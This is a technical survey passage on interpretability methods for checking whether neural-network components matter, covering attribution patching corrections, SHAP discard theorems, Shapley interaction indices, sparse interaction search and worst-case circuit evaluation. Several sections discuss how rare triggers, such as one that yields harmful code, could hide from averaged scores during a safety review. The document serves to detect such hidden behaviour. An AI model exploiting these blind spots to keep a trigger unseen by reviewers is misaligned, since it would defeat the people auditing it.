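The second cause is near-cancellation between direct and indirect effects, which AtP* handles with GradDrop. Written as a formula, the GradDrop score is

ĉ(n) = average over prompt pairs of [ 1/(L − 1) × Σ over layers ℓ of | Î_ℓ(n) | ]

Here L is the number of layers, and Î_ℓ is the estimate after blocking the gradient through layer ℓ. The divisor is L − 1 because the estimate is always zero when the blocked layer is the component's own.

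The component discussed earlier has a direct effect of 5 and an estimated indirect effect of −4.998. If it is in a model with 32 layers and its whole indirect effect passes through one later layer, blocking its own layer gives 0, blocking that later layer gives 5, and blocking any of the other 30 gives 0.002. GradDrop's score is then (5 + 30 × 0.002)/31, or about 0.16. The true total is 0.1, so GradDrop no longer misses a component that plain attribution patching scored at 0.002. But the final score still hides the direct effect of 5, because GradDrop averages over layers. To find it, a reviewer would have to look at the 32 separate estimates.

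GradDrop needs one backward pass per layer, or about half as many if one reuses intermediate results. Kramár and colleagues found it less helpful when they averaged over many prompt pairs, because near-cancellation tends to be specific to one pair. They recommend leaving it out for distributions of prompts. This is good advice for someone who wants the average effect, but less so for someone worried about one unusual pair.

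They acknowledge this limit. Some components in the recipient-naming task responded only to one particular name, and such a component gets a low average score even when real patching measures every effect exactly. They think whether this is desirable depends on the practitioner's goal.

### Bounding the largest missed effect

AtP* can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues add a test that puts an upper limit on the effect of anything outside the top of the ranking (the top 1,024 components in their examples). It works as follows:

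1. Pick a prompt pair at random and choose a random set of components, including each one with probability p. They used 1% or 3%.
2. Patch the whole set at once and record the change in the output.
3. Repeat this many times. For each component, take the average change for sets that include it and subtract the average change for sets that omit it.
4. Find the smallest threshold θ for which a statistical test rejects, for every component outside the top group, the hypothesis that its effect is θ or larger.

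This kind of evidence is attractive for a safety argument because it gives a number with a confidence level, covers every remaining component, and takes much less compute over a distribution of prompts than patching each component on each pair.

The difference in step 3 equals a component's own effect only if the effect of patching a set is the sum of its members' separate effects. That is the additivity assumption. Kramár and colleagues work out what happens when it fails in a simple way, with a fixed interaction σ between each pair of components. The expected result for component n is then

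I(n) + p × Σ over other components m of σ(n, m)

where I(n) is the true effect of patching n alone. They describe the second term as a small bias, since p is small, but the sum runs over every other component in the model. Suppose that n has a true effect of 1 and an interaction of −0.01 with each of 10,000 others. At p = 1%, the expected result is 1 − 0.01 × 100 = 0. Collecting more samples would tighten the bound around zero, with growing confidence in the wrong answer.

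Running the test at two values of p would reveal the interactions in this case, because the expected result at p = 3% is −2 instead of 0, a large enough shift to notice. But it would not help with v = 6 · i · (j − k), where the interactions of i with j and k are equal and opposite, so the expected result for i is zero at every p. That result is correct for patching i alone, but it doesn't measure what i does once something else has disabled k. A reviewer has to accept additivity, or at least assume that interactions are few and weak, before relying on the bound, so the test cannot settle a dispute over whether effects are additive.

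The test also assumes that the measured changes are roughly normally distributed and not skewed. Kramár and colleagues found this to be mostly true when they inspected their data, but inspection would not reveal a rare effect that the sample had missed. When the test runs over a distribution of prompts, it bounds only the average effect across them.

### Correcting for curvature

AtP* repairs the two causes of error that its developers had identified. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, take a more general approach. Let a be a component's clean activation, δ the change that patching makes to it, and M the output as a function of the activation. Then

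M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The left side is the true patching effect. Attribution patching keeps only the first term on the right. The matrix H, called the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of M, so the second term measures how much the gradient changes along the direction of the patch. A second backward pass computes this term without building the full matrix, and the corrected estimate takes about 2.8 times as long as the original.

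A correction based only on the curvature of the neuron's own activation function would take less compute, but Zhang and Wang found that it doesn't work because most of the curvature comes from the rest of the network. In three families of models, the network-level curvature was between 2 and 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting with the local value gave errors above 750%, worse than making no correction.

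The second-order term also provides a warning sign. The reliability score is

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |∇M · δ|)

or the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. A value far below 1 suggests that the estimate is sound, while a value near 1 means that the error could be as large as the estimate. On Pythia-410M, flagging every component with R above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. It also flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flags were correct. For a screening test that costs little, this seems a reasonable trade.

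When the estimate is exactly zero, R has no value, because the formula divides by zero. This is awkward for a reviewer who wants to know whether a zero can be trusted. Zhang and Wang offer two substitutes. One is to look at the absolute size of the possible error, which is at most

½ |δᵀHδ| + L₃‖δ‖³/6

where L₃ limits how quickly the Hessian can change along the path. The other is a convention that sets R to infinity, so that the procedure always flags the component and computes its correction.

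Both substitutes err towards more checking, but neither is a guarantee. Nobody knows the true L₃ for a large model, so Zhang and Wang estimate it from three points along the path. With that estimate, the bound on the remainder held in 82% of the cases they tested in GPT-2 and 95% of those in Gemma-2-2B. Neither substitute helps with a silent component. If its activation is the same on both prompts, δ is zero, and so are the estimate, the correction and the bound.

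The score also seems to work worst for components with the smallest true effects. When Zhang and Wang divided components into quartiles by the size of their true effect, R separated good estimates from bad ones almost perfectly in the top three quartiles (an AUROC above 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Across all components in Pythia-410M, the AUROC was only 0.70.

For large patches, a single correction may be far too small or may overshoot. The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps, computes the gradient and the second-order term afresh at each one, and adds up the results:

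Σ over k = 1 to K of [ ∇M(aₖ₋₁) · δ/K + δᵀH(aₖ₋₁)δ / (2K²) ]

where aₖ₋₁ is the activation at the start of step k. The limit on the remaining error shrinks with the square of K. Saturated attention shows why this matters. In the example above, a single correction improves the estimate only from −0.0009 to −0.01, when the true change is about −1. But R is about 10, so the component gets a flag, and five steps give −0.86.

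Zhang and Wang tested the corrections on models with up to 9 billion parameters. Their main measure is the average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the full range of effects. A selection of their results:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, naming the recipient | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
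| Llama-3.1-8B, naming the recipient | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, naming the recipient | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, recalling facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The gains are large in the first two rows. In the third, one step overshoots badly, and five steps correct most of the error. On factual recall, even five steps leave an error of more than half the range.

The correction can also raise an important component that was ranked far too low, which matters more to a reviewer than accuracy on the top five. Head L4H11 in GPT-2, which detects repeated words, has the seventh-largest true effect on the recipient-naming task, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and so ranked the head 27th. The one-step correction moved it up to 12th. Its reliability score was 1.32, so a reviewer following the procedure would have known to check it.

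A different repair uses a few exact measurements to correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that many components' errors have the same sign on a single prompt. Their method, Guided-AP, runs real patching on a small sample of components and shifts every unmeasured estimate by the sample's median error. It spends the rest of its budget measuring the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the whole budget on the largest estimates.

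Guided-AP can also estimate each component's typical error from a few earlier prompts, which cut the error in average effects on factual recall by 75% to 79%. These errors mostly had the same sign, so averaging over more prompts would not have removed them.

However, the median describes a typical component, and the dangerous case is unusual. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error. If one of these has an estimate near zero, shifting it by the median will barely change it, and the single-prompt method will measure it exactly only if the random sample includes it. In a layer of 14,336 neurons, 256 exact measurements cover fewer than 2% of them.

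All these corrections try to estimate the effect of patching one component by itself. Zhang and Wang leave out the terms for pairs of components, which would require a number of computations quadratic in the number of components. Even a perfect correction reproduces any cancellation in the effect it estimates. For the earlier curve 4x(1 − x), with a patch from 0 to 1, attribution patching gives 4 and the second-order term is −4, so the corrected estimate is exactly 0.

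### When a feature can safely be discarded

The most direct support for discarding low-scoring features is a theorem in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025). Scientists who use SHAP often average the absolute SHAP values of each feature over their data and treat a low average as a sign that the feature is unimportant. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg show that this inference, as usually made, is unsound even when the average is exactly zero.

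The counterexample from Bhattacharjee and colleagues has two features, and all the data lie on a ring. SHAP fills in absent features from randomly chosen data points, and many of the combinations fall outside the ring, in its hole or in the corners around it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the function's values off the ring so that the SHAP value of feature 1 is zero at every point on the ring, even though the function varies with feature 1 on the ring. Taking absolute values doesn't help, because the effects cancel within each SHAP value.

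A smaller version fits on a grid. Suppose the data consist of four equally common points, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the function is

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ (1 − 4x₂²)

On the data, f is 1 at (1, 0), −1 at (−1, 0) and 0 at the other two points, so x₁ clearly matters. At (1, 0), fixing x₁ alone changes the average output from 0 to −1, because half of the random values of x₂ give a corner such as (1, 1), where f is −3. Fixing x₁ after x₂ changes the average from 0 to 1. The SHAP value of x₁ is the mean of −1 and +1, which is 0, and it is also 0 at the other three points.

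The theorem shows that this trick cannot work everywhere. A recombination is a point formed by taking each feature's value from a possibly different data point. If a feature's SHAP value is zero at every recombination, the function doesn't depend on that feature at any of them, and one can discard it. The converse also holds. In the grid example, the recombinations include the corners, and at (1, 1) the SHAP value of x₁ is −2.

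With two features the proof is short. Write g(x₁) for the average output with x₁ fixed, h(x₂) for the average with x₂ fixed, and c for the overall average. If the SHAP value of x₁ is zero everywhere, then

f(x₁, x₂) = h(x₂) + c − g(x₁)

Averaging both sides over x₂ turns the left side into g(x₁) and the right side into a constant minus g(x₁). So g is constant, and f depends only on x₂. Hiding the effect of x₁ at one point requires an opposite effect at another point, and eventually there are no points left for it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues needed much heavier algebra to prove the same result for more than two features.

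The only extra step in practice is to shuffle each column of the data table independently before computing the SHAP values. Shuffling keeps each feature's values but breaks the links between features. In the grid example, it raises the mean absolute SHAP value of x₁ from 0 to 0.5. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that the approach also works with KernelSHAP, the most popular way to approximate SHAP values, apart from an error term that is usually small. They recommend it only as a sound version of a common practice, not as the best way to select features.

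Measured averages are rarely exactly zero, so they also prove a version of the result for small averages. If f has d features and takes values between 0 and 1, and one feature's mean absolute SHAP value over recombinations is at most ε, then some function that ignores that feature matches f with a mean squared error below d²ε.

This limits how much cancellation can hide, but it does not prevent dilution. With ten features and ε = 0.0001, the limit on the mean squared error is 0.01. A function that ignores the feature could then be wrong by the full distance from 0 to 1 on nearly 1% of recombinations. The factor d² also makes the guarantee weak for networks. A constant prediction of 1/2 has a mean squared error of at most 1/4, so with 234 components the theorem gives no tighter limit unless ε is below about 0.000005.

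Shuffling can make a rare effect rarer. Suppose a trigger consists of three features that always occur together, in one input in a thousand. After each feature is shuffled independently, all three appear together in about one row in a billion. The exact-zero theorem still covers that row, but a sampled average will almost certainly miss it.

Applying the theorem to a network's components would mean treating their activations as features and shuffling them across prompts. Later activations depend on earlier ones, so many of the resulting combinations could never occur in the running model, and a component might score highly only because of them. A more serious problem is that shuffling only rearranges the values recorded on the reference prompts. If a component outputs 0 on every one of those prompts, shuffling its activations changes nothing.

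## The view that interactions must be measured

In the example v = 6 · i · (j − k), the Shapley value of component i is exactly zero, so computing it more accurately would not reveal the component's influence. Component i raises the harmful output when it joins j and lowers it when it joins k. Researchers who study interactions conclude that a single score per component cannot distinguish these cases, so they score joint effects separately.

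### Scores for joint effects

The simplest interaction score is the second difference:

v(ij) − v(i) − v(j) + v(∅)

This is the effect of adding i and j together minus the effects of adding each alone. It is zero if the two effects simply add up. In the example, v(ij) is 6 and the other three terms are 0, so the score for (i, j) is +6. The same calculation gives −6 for (i, k) and 0 for (j, k).

One can also take the difference on top of any coalition T of other components:

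Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

If T contains all the other components, the second difference can be computed using only ablations of the intact model. In the example, ablating i alone or both i and k leaves the output at 0, while ablating k alone raises it to 6. Ablating k therefore changes the output only when i is in place, and the second difference for the two is −6.

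Harsanyi dividends, which the economist John Harsanyi introduced in the 1950s, extend the idea to sets of any size. The dividend of a set S is whatever S contributes beyond all its smaller subsets:

a(S) = Σ over T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) explains that the dividends of all the subsets of a coalition add up to the coalition's exact value. The example has only two non-zero dividends, +6 for {i, j} and −6 for {i, k}. The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of its subset, so i receives +3 from one and −3 from the other, which cancel. The full set of dividends preserves all the information about coalition values, but there are 2ⁿ dividends for n components.

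The Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens put on an axiomatic footing in 1999, gives a shorter summary. For a pair, it averages the second difference over all coalitions of the other components:

I(i, j) = Σ over T ⊆ N∖{i, j} of [ |T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × Δᵢⱼ(T)

In the example, the second differences are the same whether or not the third component is present, so the index again gives +6, −6 and 0.

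### Choosing an index

The axioms behind the Shapley value allow only one score for a single component, but Tsai and colleagues point out that they allow many for a pair. Each index adds a further requirement to settle the matter. The indices disagree when an effect involves more components than they report on. Suppose that v = 6 · a · b · c, so that all three components must be present, and that a reviewer computes scores only for single components and pairs:

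| Index | Each component | Each pair | Sum of all scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley interaction index | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Faith-Shap | −1 | 3 | 6 |
| n-Shapley values | −1 | 3 | 6 |
| Integrated Hessians | 2/3 | 4/3 | 6 |

The Shapley interaction index keeps the ordinary Shapley values as its scores for single components. Those scores already add up to the full 6, so adding the pair scores gives a total of 15, which has no direct meaning.

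*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) makes the scores add up to the correct total again. It scores a single component by what that component adds to the empty coalition, so the score contains no interactions, and it assigns the joint effects of all larger groups to pairs, the highest order reported here. Faith-Shap instead uses the scores that best predict v across all coalitions while matching it exactly for the empty and full ones.

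*SHAP-IQ* (2023) covers several indices, including the n-Shapley values. These keep the Shapley interaction index for the highest order and adjust the lower orders so that the values add up to the correct total. They match Faith-Shap here but can differ when four or more components interact.

In 2021, Joseph Janizek, Pascal Sturmfels and Su-In Lee published Integrated Hessians, a method that applies integrated gradients twice. It preserves completeness, meaning that all the scores, including each component's score with itself, sum to the change in output from the baseline. As with integrated gradients, positive and negative contributions along the path can cancel.

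The choice of index can change the sign of a score. Tsai and colleagues imagine 11 people working on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1, and each pair loses 0.1 through poor cooperation. Once two others are present, the second difference for any pair is −0.1. Faith-Shap gives the pair −0.091, the Shapley interaction index gives 0, and Shapley-Taylor gives +0.1. Someone who saw only the Shapley-Taylor score would think these people work better together.

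### Shapley residuals

A reviewer may first want to know which Shapley values hide interactions, and *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) measures this directly. The coalitions can be drawn as the corners of a cube, with each edge representing the addition of one component. Component i's marginal contributions lie on the four edges in its direction, and in the example they are 0, +6, −6 and 0.

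The method finds the game whose differences come as close as possible to these values on i's edges and to zero on all other edges. i's Shapley value is this game's value for the full coalition minus its value for the empty one, and the residual is the part of the target values that the game's differences fail to match. The residual is zero only if i contributes the same amount to every coalition. In the example, i's residual has a length of 6, compared with about 8.5 for its marginal contributions, so the score of 0 leaves out most of the pattern.

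Kumar and colleagues present residuals as a warning against reading too much into Shapley values, and residuals serve that purpose well here. But a residual does not identify j and k as the partners responsible, and computing it exactly requires evaluating every coalition.

### Pair scores are averages too

A pair score averages over coalitions of the remaining components, so its terms can cancel, as they can in a Shapley value. For example, v = 6 · i · j · (k − l) is 0 unless both i and j are present. Their second difference is +6 if only k is present, −6 if only l is present, and 0 if both or neither are. These values average to 0, so the score for (i, j) is 0.

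This example is not quite as bad as it looks. The Shapley interaction index gives +3 to (i, k) and (j, k), and −3 to (i, l) and (j, l), so a reviewer who looked at every pair would still find i and j. But a slightly larger example removes that clue:

v = 6 · i · (j − k) · (l − m)

All five Shapley values are now 0, and so are all four pair scores that involve i, although there is no effect without i. The Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap scores for those pairs are also 0. Component i shows up only in triples, such as {i, j, l}, which has a dividend of +6. A reviewer could compute triple scores, but someone could then build an example that hides i from those as well.

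The number of scores also grows quickly. A set of 1,000 components contains 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. The smallest neuron count in Li and Subramani's study, 229,376, gives about 26 billion pairs. Even with 1,000 components, testing every pair at the usual 5% significance level would produce about 25,000 false positives if no pair interacted.

### Searching for a few large interactions

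If only a few interactions are large, researchers can look for those without testing every set. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, do this by writing the output as a sum of parity terms, known as a Fourier transform:

v(S) = Σ over T ⊆ N of (−1)^|S ∩ T| × F(T)

The coefficient F(T) measures how much the output depends on whether an even or odd number of T's members are present. Kang and colleagues assume that nearly all coefficients are close to zero (sparsity) and that the large ones involve few components, usually fewer than five.

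They choose which components to mask so that the coefficients fall into groups, and each measurement gives the sum of one group. When a group contains only one large coefficient, they can identify its members from the way its sign changes across related masks. An error-correcting code, of the kind engineers use to recover messages from noisy channels, makes this step robust. The number of model runs is roughly

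3 × 2⁸ × 5 × log n

With logarithms to base 2, that is about 38,000 runs for 1,000 components, less than a tenth of the number of pairs. The search also covers larger sets. In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, it ranked the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary first among all 341,376 possible triples.

This handles the last invented example well. The function v = 6 · i · (j − k) · (l − m) has only eight non-zero Fourier coefficients out of 32, and four of them include i. A search that goes beyond pairs can therefore find i.

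The coefficients also yield a simpler score, called influence, which is the sum of F(T)² over all sets T that contain a component. It equals a quarter of the component's mean squared marginal contribution, with every coalition weighted equally. Because the terms are squared, they cannot cancel, and all three components in v = 6 · i · (j − k) have an influence of 4.5. A reviewer can therefore check whether i matters without pair scores, but needs them to find out which components it works with.

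The remaining difficulty is the number of model runs required. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces it about tenfold by also assuming that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that when a set of components has a large interaction, its smaller subsets usually do too. The method runs the model with random masks, fits an ensemble of decision trees to the outputs, and extracts the Fourier coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to reproduce most of what the trees had learned.

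Kang and colleagues tested words, sentences and image patches, but Butler and colleagues also tested attention heads in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They studied three groups of 96 heads, one from the first three layers, one from three middle layers and one from the last three. For each group, they switched off random subsets of heads 5,000 times and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice US history questions. They then chose which heads to keep in two ways, one using the fitted interactions and the other using a linear regression that ignored interactions.

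On the 111 held-out questions, the models pruned with ProxySPEX were more accurate at every reported level of pruning. Interactions explained a larger share of the variation in later layers, and most of the increase came from interactions between heads in the same layer. These results are direct evidence that additive scores miss something useful about real attention heads.

Each set of switched-off heads took about 1.7 seconds to test, so the 5,000 runs took under two and a half hours. At that speed, testing every pair among 1,000 components once would take about ten days, and testing every triple once would take about nine years.

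The evidence for hierarchy partly supports trusting averages. On 20 examples from each of two tasks, Butler and colleagues took the largest interactions and removed one member at a time. On average, more than 80% of the resulting smaller sets were also among the largest interactions. If network components behave like the words and image patches in that test, a component involved in a large interaction will usually have a visible effect of its own.

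Component i is an exception, because {i, j} has a large coefficient while {i} has none. ProxySPEX is likely to do worst on such exceptions. Decision trees choose the split that most improves the fit at each step, and when an interaction has no visible smaller part, no first split on its components noticeably improves the fit. Butler and colleagues found that the trees performed poorly in a simulation with ten five-way interactions and no smaller ones.

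### Whether sparsity holds on rare inputs

These methods can analyse one input at a time, so a reviewer who already has a trigger can apply them to it. Kang and colleagues did something similar with an unusual version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a four-way interaction between both uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. A sparse description therefore worked on an atypical input, but the test covered words rather than model components, and a single prompt cannot establish a general rule.

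Sparsity on inputs without the trigger is much weaker evidence. In the Llama experiment, v was the average accuracy over 120 history questions. An interaction that decided the answer to one question would change v by only 0.8 percentage points, and one that produced harmful code in response to a trigger would not change v.

A rare behaviour might also depend on many components at once. Suppose a harmful answer requires ten components to be present. The Fourier transform spreads this one large effect over 1,024 coefficients, each about a thousandth of its size. If random masking keeps each component half the time, all ten are present in only one run in 1,024. A model fitted to these runs could omit the interaction and still predict nearly all of them correctly.

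Random masking also provides little information about the intact model. When each of 96 heads has an even chance of staying on, almost every run keeps between 33 and 63 of them. Butler and colleagues rescaled the remaining heads to compensate, but their fit still depends mostly on models missing about half the heads in three layers.

Even the kind of interaction can change with the inputs. Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, considers a logic gate that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Suppose each input is 1 with probability p. Forcing one input from 0 to 1 then changes the average output by |1 − 2p|. At p = 1/2 the change is zero, and the inputs have an effect only jointly. At p = 0.01 the change is 0.98, so each input appears to have a large effect by itself. Only the reference distribution differs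 between the two cases. I see no reason to expect a network's large interactions to stay the same when its inputs change from ordinary prompts to a trigger.

### Separating synergy from redundancy

Components show *synergy* when they achieve more together than separately, and *redundancy* when they can substitute for one another. Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, computed Harsanyi dividends for heads in three language models and reported redundancy in every triple. However, v in that study is the entropy of the positions the heads attend to most, so the dividends measure how closely attention patterns are related, not the heads' effect on the model's answers.

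The sample may also have been too small. Nearly all the pair scores for the model BERT were 6.215, which is the natural logarithm of 500, the number of examples. Any two heads would get this score if neither head's recorded pattern repeated across the examples. When Bouchaffra removed the lowest-scoring 20% of heads from GPT-2, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 28.4 to 33.4. Random removal raised it more, to about 38, but the low-scoring heads still mattered as a group.

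Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues argued in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (June 2026) that signed pair scores are the wrong format for this question. Their main example is a function of three binary inputs that outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. No pair of inputs carries any information about the output without the third. Indices that score triples separately give every pair 0, while those that include the triple's effect in the pair scores give ±1/4, as though the pairs interacted on their own. The proof shows how misleading a list of pair scores can be, but it covers only functions with this kind of structure, and a triple score would detect the effect.

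They replace the single score with three numbers. Let g(C) be the improvement in the model's loss when a component joins coalition C. Then

- uniqueness is the smallest g(C) over all coalitions;
- redundancy is g(∅) minus that minimum;
- synergy is the largest g(C) minus g(∅).

Under the same definitions, the marginal contributions of i in v = 6 · i · (j − k) give a uniqueness of −6, a redundancy of 6 and a synergy of 6. The definitions use extremes instead of averages, so effects in different coalitions can't cancel.

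Aghilar and colleagues applied this to ten GPT-2 heads on the recipient-naming task, using mean ablation. Ten heads have only 1,024 coalitions, so they measured all of them, which took about 21 minutes on an ordinary processor. For each of the 45 pairs, they recorded the strongest synergy and the strongest redundancy in any coalition of the other eight heads. Synergy was larger in 35 pairs and redundancy in ten. Some averages by the heads' known roles:

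| Heads | Pairs | Mean synergy | Mean redundancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Induction with S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Induction with previous-token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Name movers with one another | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| S-inhibition with one another | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Duplicate-token with induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |

S-inhibition heads can steer the model away from the repeated name only if earlier heads have detected the repetition, so their strong synergy with an induction head makes sense. The strongest redundancy was between induction head L5H5 and duplicate-token head L3H0, which both help detect repeated names.

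Aghilar and colleagues name L5H5 and S-inhibition head L7H3 as the most synergistic pair, with a synergy minus redundancy of 0.193. This conflicts with their table, where L5H5's four pairs with S-inhibition heads average 0.380, so at least one of those pairs must score 0.380 or higher. The group result is safer to rely on than the ranking of individual pairs. The table also contradicts their prediction that heads with the same role would be mainly redundant, since synergy exceeds redundancy for both the name movers and the S-inhibition heads.

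Their main safety claim is that some heads look negligible individually but contribute strongly alongside others. Restoring name mover L9H9 while the other nine heads stayed ablated changed the logit difference by −0.05, but the head's synergy was 0.59. The figures for previous-token head L4H11 were −0.02 and 0.46. They also include L10H0 in this group, but its individual effect of −0.235 was about as large in magnitude as L7H3's +0.222.

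L9H9 ranked first by insertion in Vaidvanathan and colleagues' experiments. It scored low here because it was tested while the S-inhibition heads that guide it were ablated.

A head's measured effect can depend heavily on which other heads are studied with it. Extending the analysis from ten heads to 26 reduced the individual effect of S-inhibition head L8H6 from 0.467 to 0.017 but raised its largest contribution in any coalition from 1.8 to 2.6. With 26 heads, there are 325 pairs and about 67 million coalitions. Researchers who only sample the coalitions can miss the one with the largest effect and report too little synergy.

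Averaging also still dilutes interactions, because each value of v in the ten-head experiment is a mean over 30 prompts. A pair of heads with a synergy of 3 on one prompt and 0 on the other 29 would score 0.1.

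## The view that unimportance needs a worst-case test

The claim that a component does not matter covers every relevant case, so a single counterexample refutes it. An average is a poor test of this claim because it can hide a large effect that occurs in only a few cases. On this view, a reviewer should search for the input, or the combination of removed components, that makes the effect largest. The strictest null hypothesis that Raskutti and colleagues define already takes this approach, since it requires the largest possible change in the output to be zero. In practice, it is hard to find that largest change, or prove a limit on it, because a network has far too many cases to check.

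### Inputs on which a circuit fails

Anyone who proposes a circuit also claims that nothing outside it matters for the task. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ran an early worst-case test of this claim on three published circuits. The first is the recipient-naming circuit in GPT-2-small. The second, in the same model, completes sentences about an event by giving an end year later than the start year. The third, in a four-layer model, reads a partly documented Python function and names the next parameter to describe.

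For each task they drew 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts and combined them into a million pairs. They ran the model on the clean prompt but gave every connection outside the circuit its value from the corrupted prompt, which is a form of resample ablation. The damage is the KL divergence

D = Σ over words w of M(w) × log [ M(w) / C(w) ]

where M(w) is the full model's probability for the next word w and C(w) is the probability after the ablation. D is zero if the two agree and large if the circuit gives little probability to a word that the model favours. They also repeated the test with matched pairs, in which the corrupted prompt kept details such as the object and place.

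| Task | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum | Mean, matched pairs | Maximum, matched pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naming the recipient | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Naming the parameter | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Giving a later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

In the worst recipient-naming case, Tiffany and Sean go to a house and Sean gives someone a basketball. The full model predicts "Tiffany" as the recipient, but the circuit assigns a higher probability to "them". The divergence of 14.64 implies that the circuit gives "Tiffany" a probability of less than one in a million.

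Six of the ten worst pairs for this task involve a kiss or a necklace, and the other four involve a basketball. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped the whole sample by object, the circuit again did especially badly on kisses and necklaces at the high percentiles. They suggest that some components outside the circuit are inactive in most sentences but become active when the object is romantic. They did not identify any such component, so this is still a guess. If one exists, it would score low on an average over all eight objects in the data.

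One could blame the random pairing, since a corrupted prompt may bring in a different object and place. Matching the pairs did cut the mean for this task almost ninefold, but it cut the maximum by only 40%. The worst case went from about three times the mean to 15 times. Eight of the ten bad matched pairs that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list still involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring. (The list starts at 7.07, so it apparently omits whichever pair produced the 8.83.)

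A large maximum does not always mean that the circuit lacks something, so a reviewer has to read the worst cases as well as measure them. In the Python task, seven of the ten worst pairs share one corrupted prompt with a parameter called "file", and the circuit tends to answer "file" although the clean prompt contains no such parameter. This may be what Li and Janson call spoofing, where the damage comes from false information in the replacement. In the year task, the worst pairs combine a late starting year such as 1694, which leaves few valid answers, with a corrupted prompt whose year ends in 01, which makes nearly every answer valid. In all ten pairs, the circuit's top answer matched the model's.

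### What a percentile leaves out

The maximum of a sample is only the worst case that somebody happened to draw. To say something about the cases nobody drew, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso derive a bound on percentiles. Write p for the percentile as a fraction, such as 0.99, and ε for a small safety margin. Sort n independent measurements and take the one at rank ⌈(p + ε)n⌉. The probability that this value is at least as large as the true percentile is

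F( ⌈(p + ε)n⌉ − 1; n, p )

where F(k; n, p) is the chance of at most k successes in n trials that each succeed with probability p. The reasoning is short. The chosen value can be too low only if at least ⌈(p + ε)n⌉ of the measurements fall below the true percentile, and each does so with probability p.

With ε = 0.005, 1,049 measurements are enough to bound the 99th percentile with 95% confidence. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence takes 31,236 measurements at ε = 0.0005. The formula makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, which is an advantage over the bound that Kramár and colleagues use. But it requires independent measurements, and the million pairs reuse the same 2,000 prompts. Counting the pairs as only 1,000 independent measurements, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest, gives 93% confidence for the 99th percentile.

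A bound on the 99.9th percentile places no limit on one case in a thousand, which is a thousand cases in a million requests. Taking more samples makes it possible to bound a higher percentile, but never the maximum. If p is the percentile written as a fraction, the largest of n measurements is at least as large as the true percentile value with probability 1 − pⁿ, which is zero at p = 1 however large n is.

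The bound also applies only to the distribution from which the samples were drawn. The recipient-naming prompts come from a few templates, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ask what would happen if Mary secretly planned to give someone an atomic bomb.

### Removal by any amount and in any combination

Picking the worst result from a random sample of removals is a weak way to search for the worst case. Using gradients to find the most damaging combination of removals is stronger, and researchers have built this idea into a method for splitting a network into components.

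The groundwork is in Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. They write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ, where each piece is the product of two vectors. A second network predicts each piece's *causal importance* g_c(x), a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input x. The method then multiplies each piece by a mask

m_c = g_c(x) + (1 − g_c(x)) × r_c

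where r_c can take any value from 0 to 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays intact, while a piece with importance 0 can have any strength from nothing to full. The predictions are correct if the output stays about the same for every choice of all the r_c at once. In other words, an unimportant piece must be removable by any amount and in any combination with other unimportant pieces.

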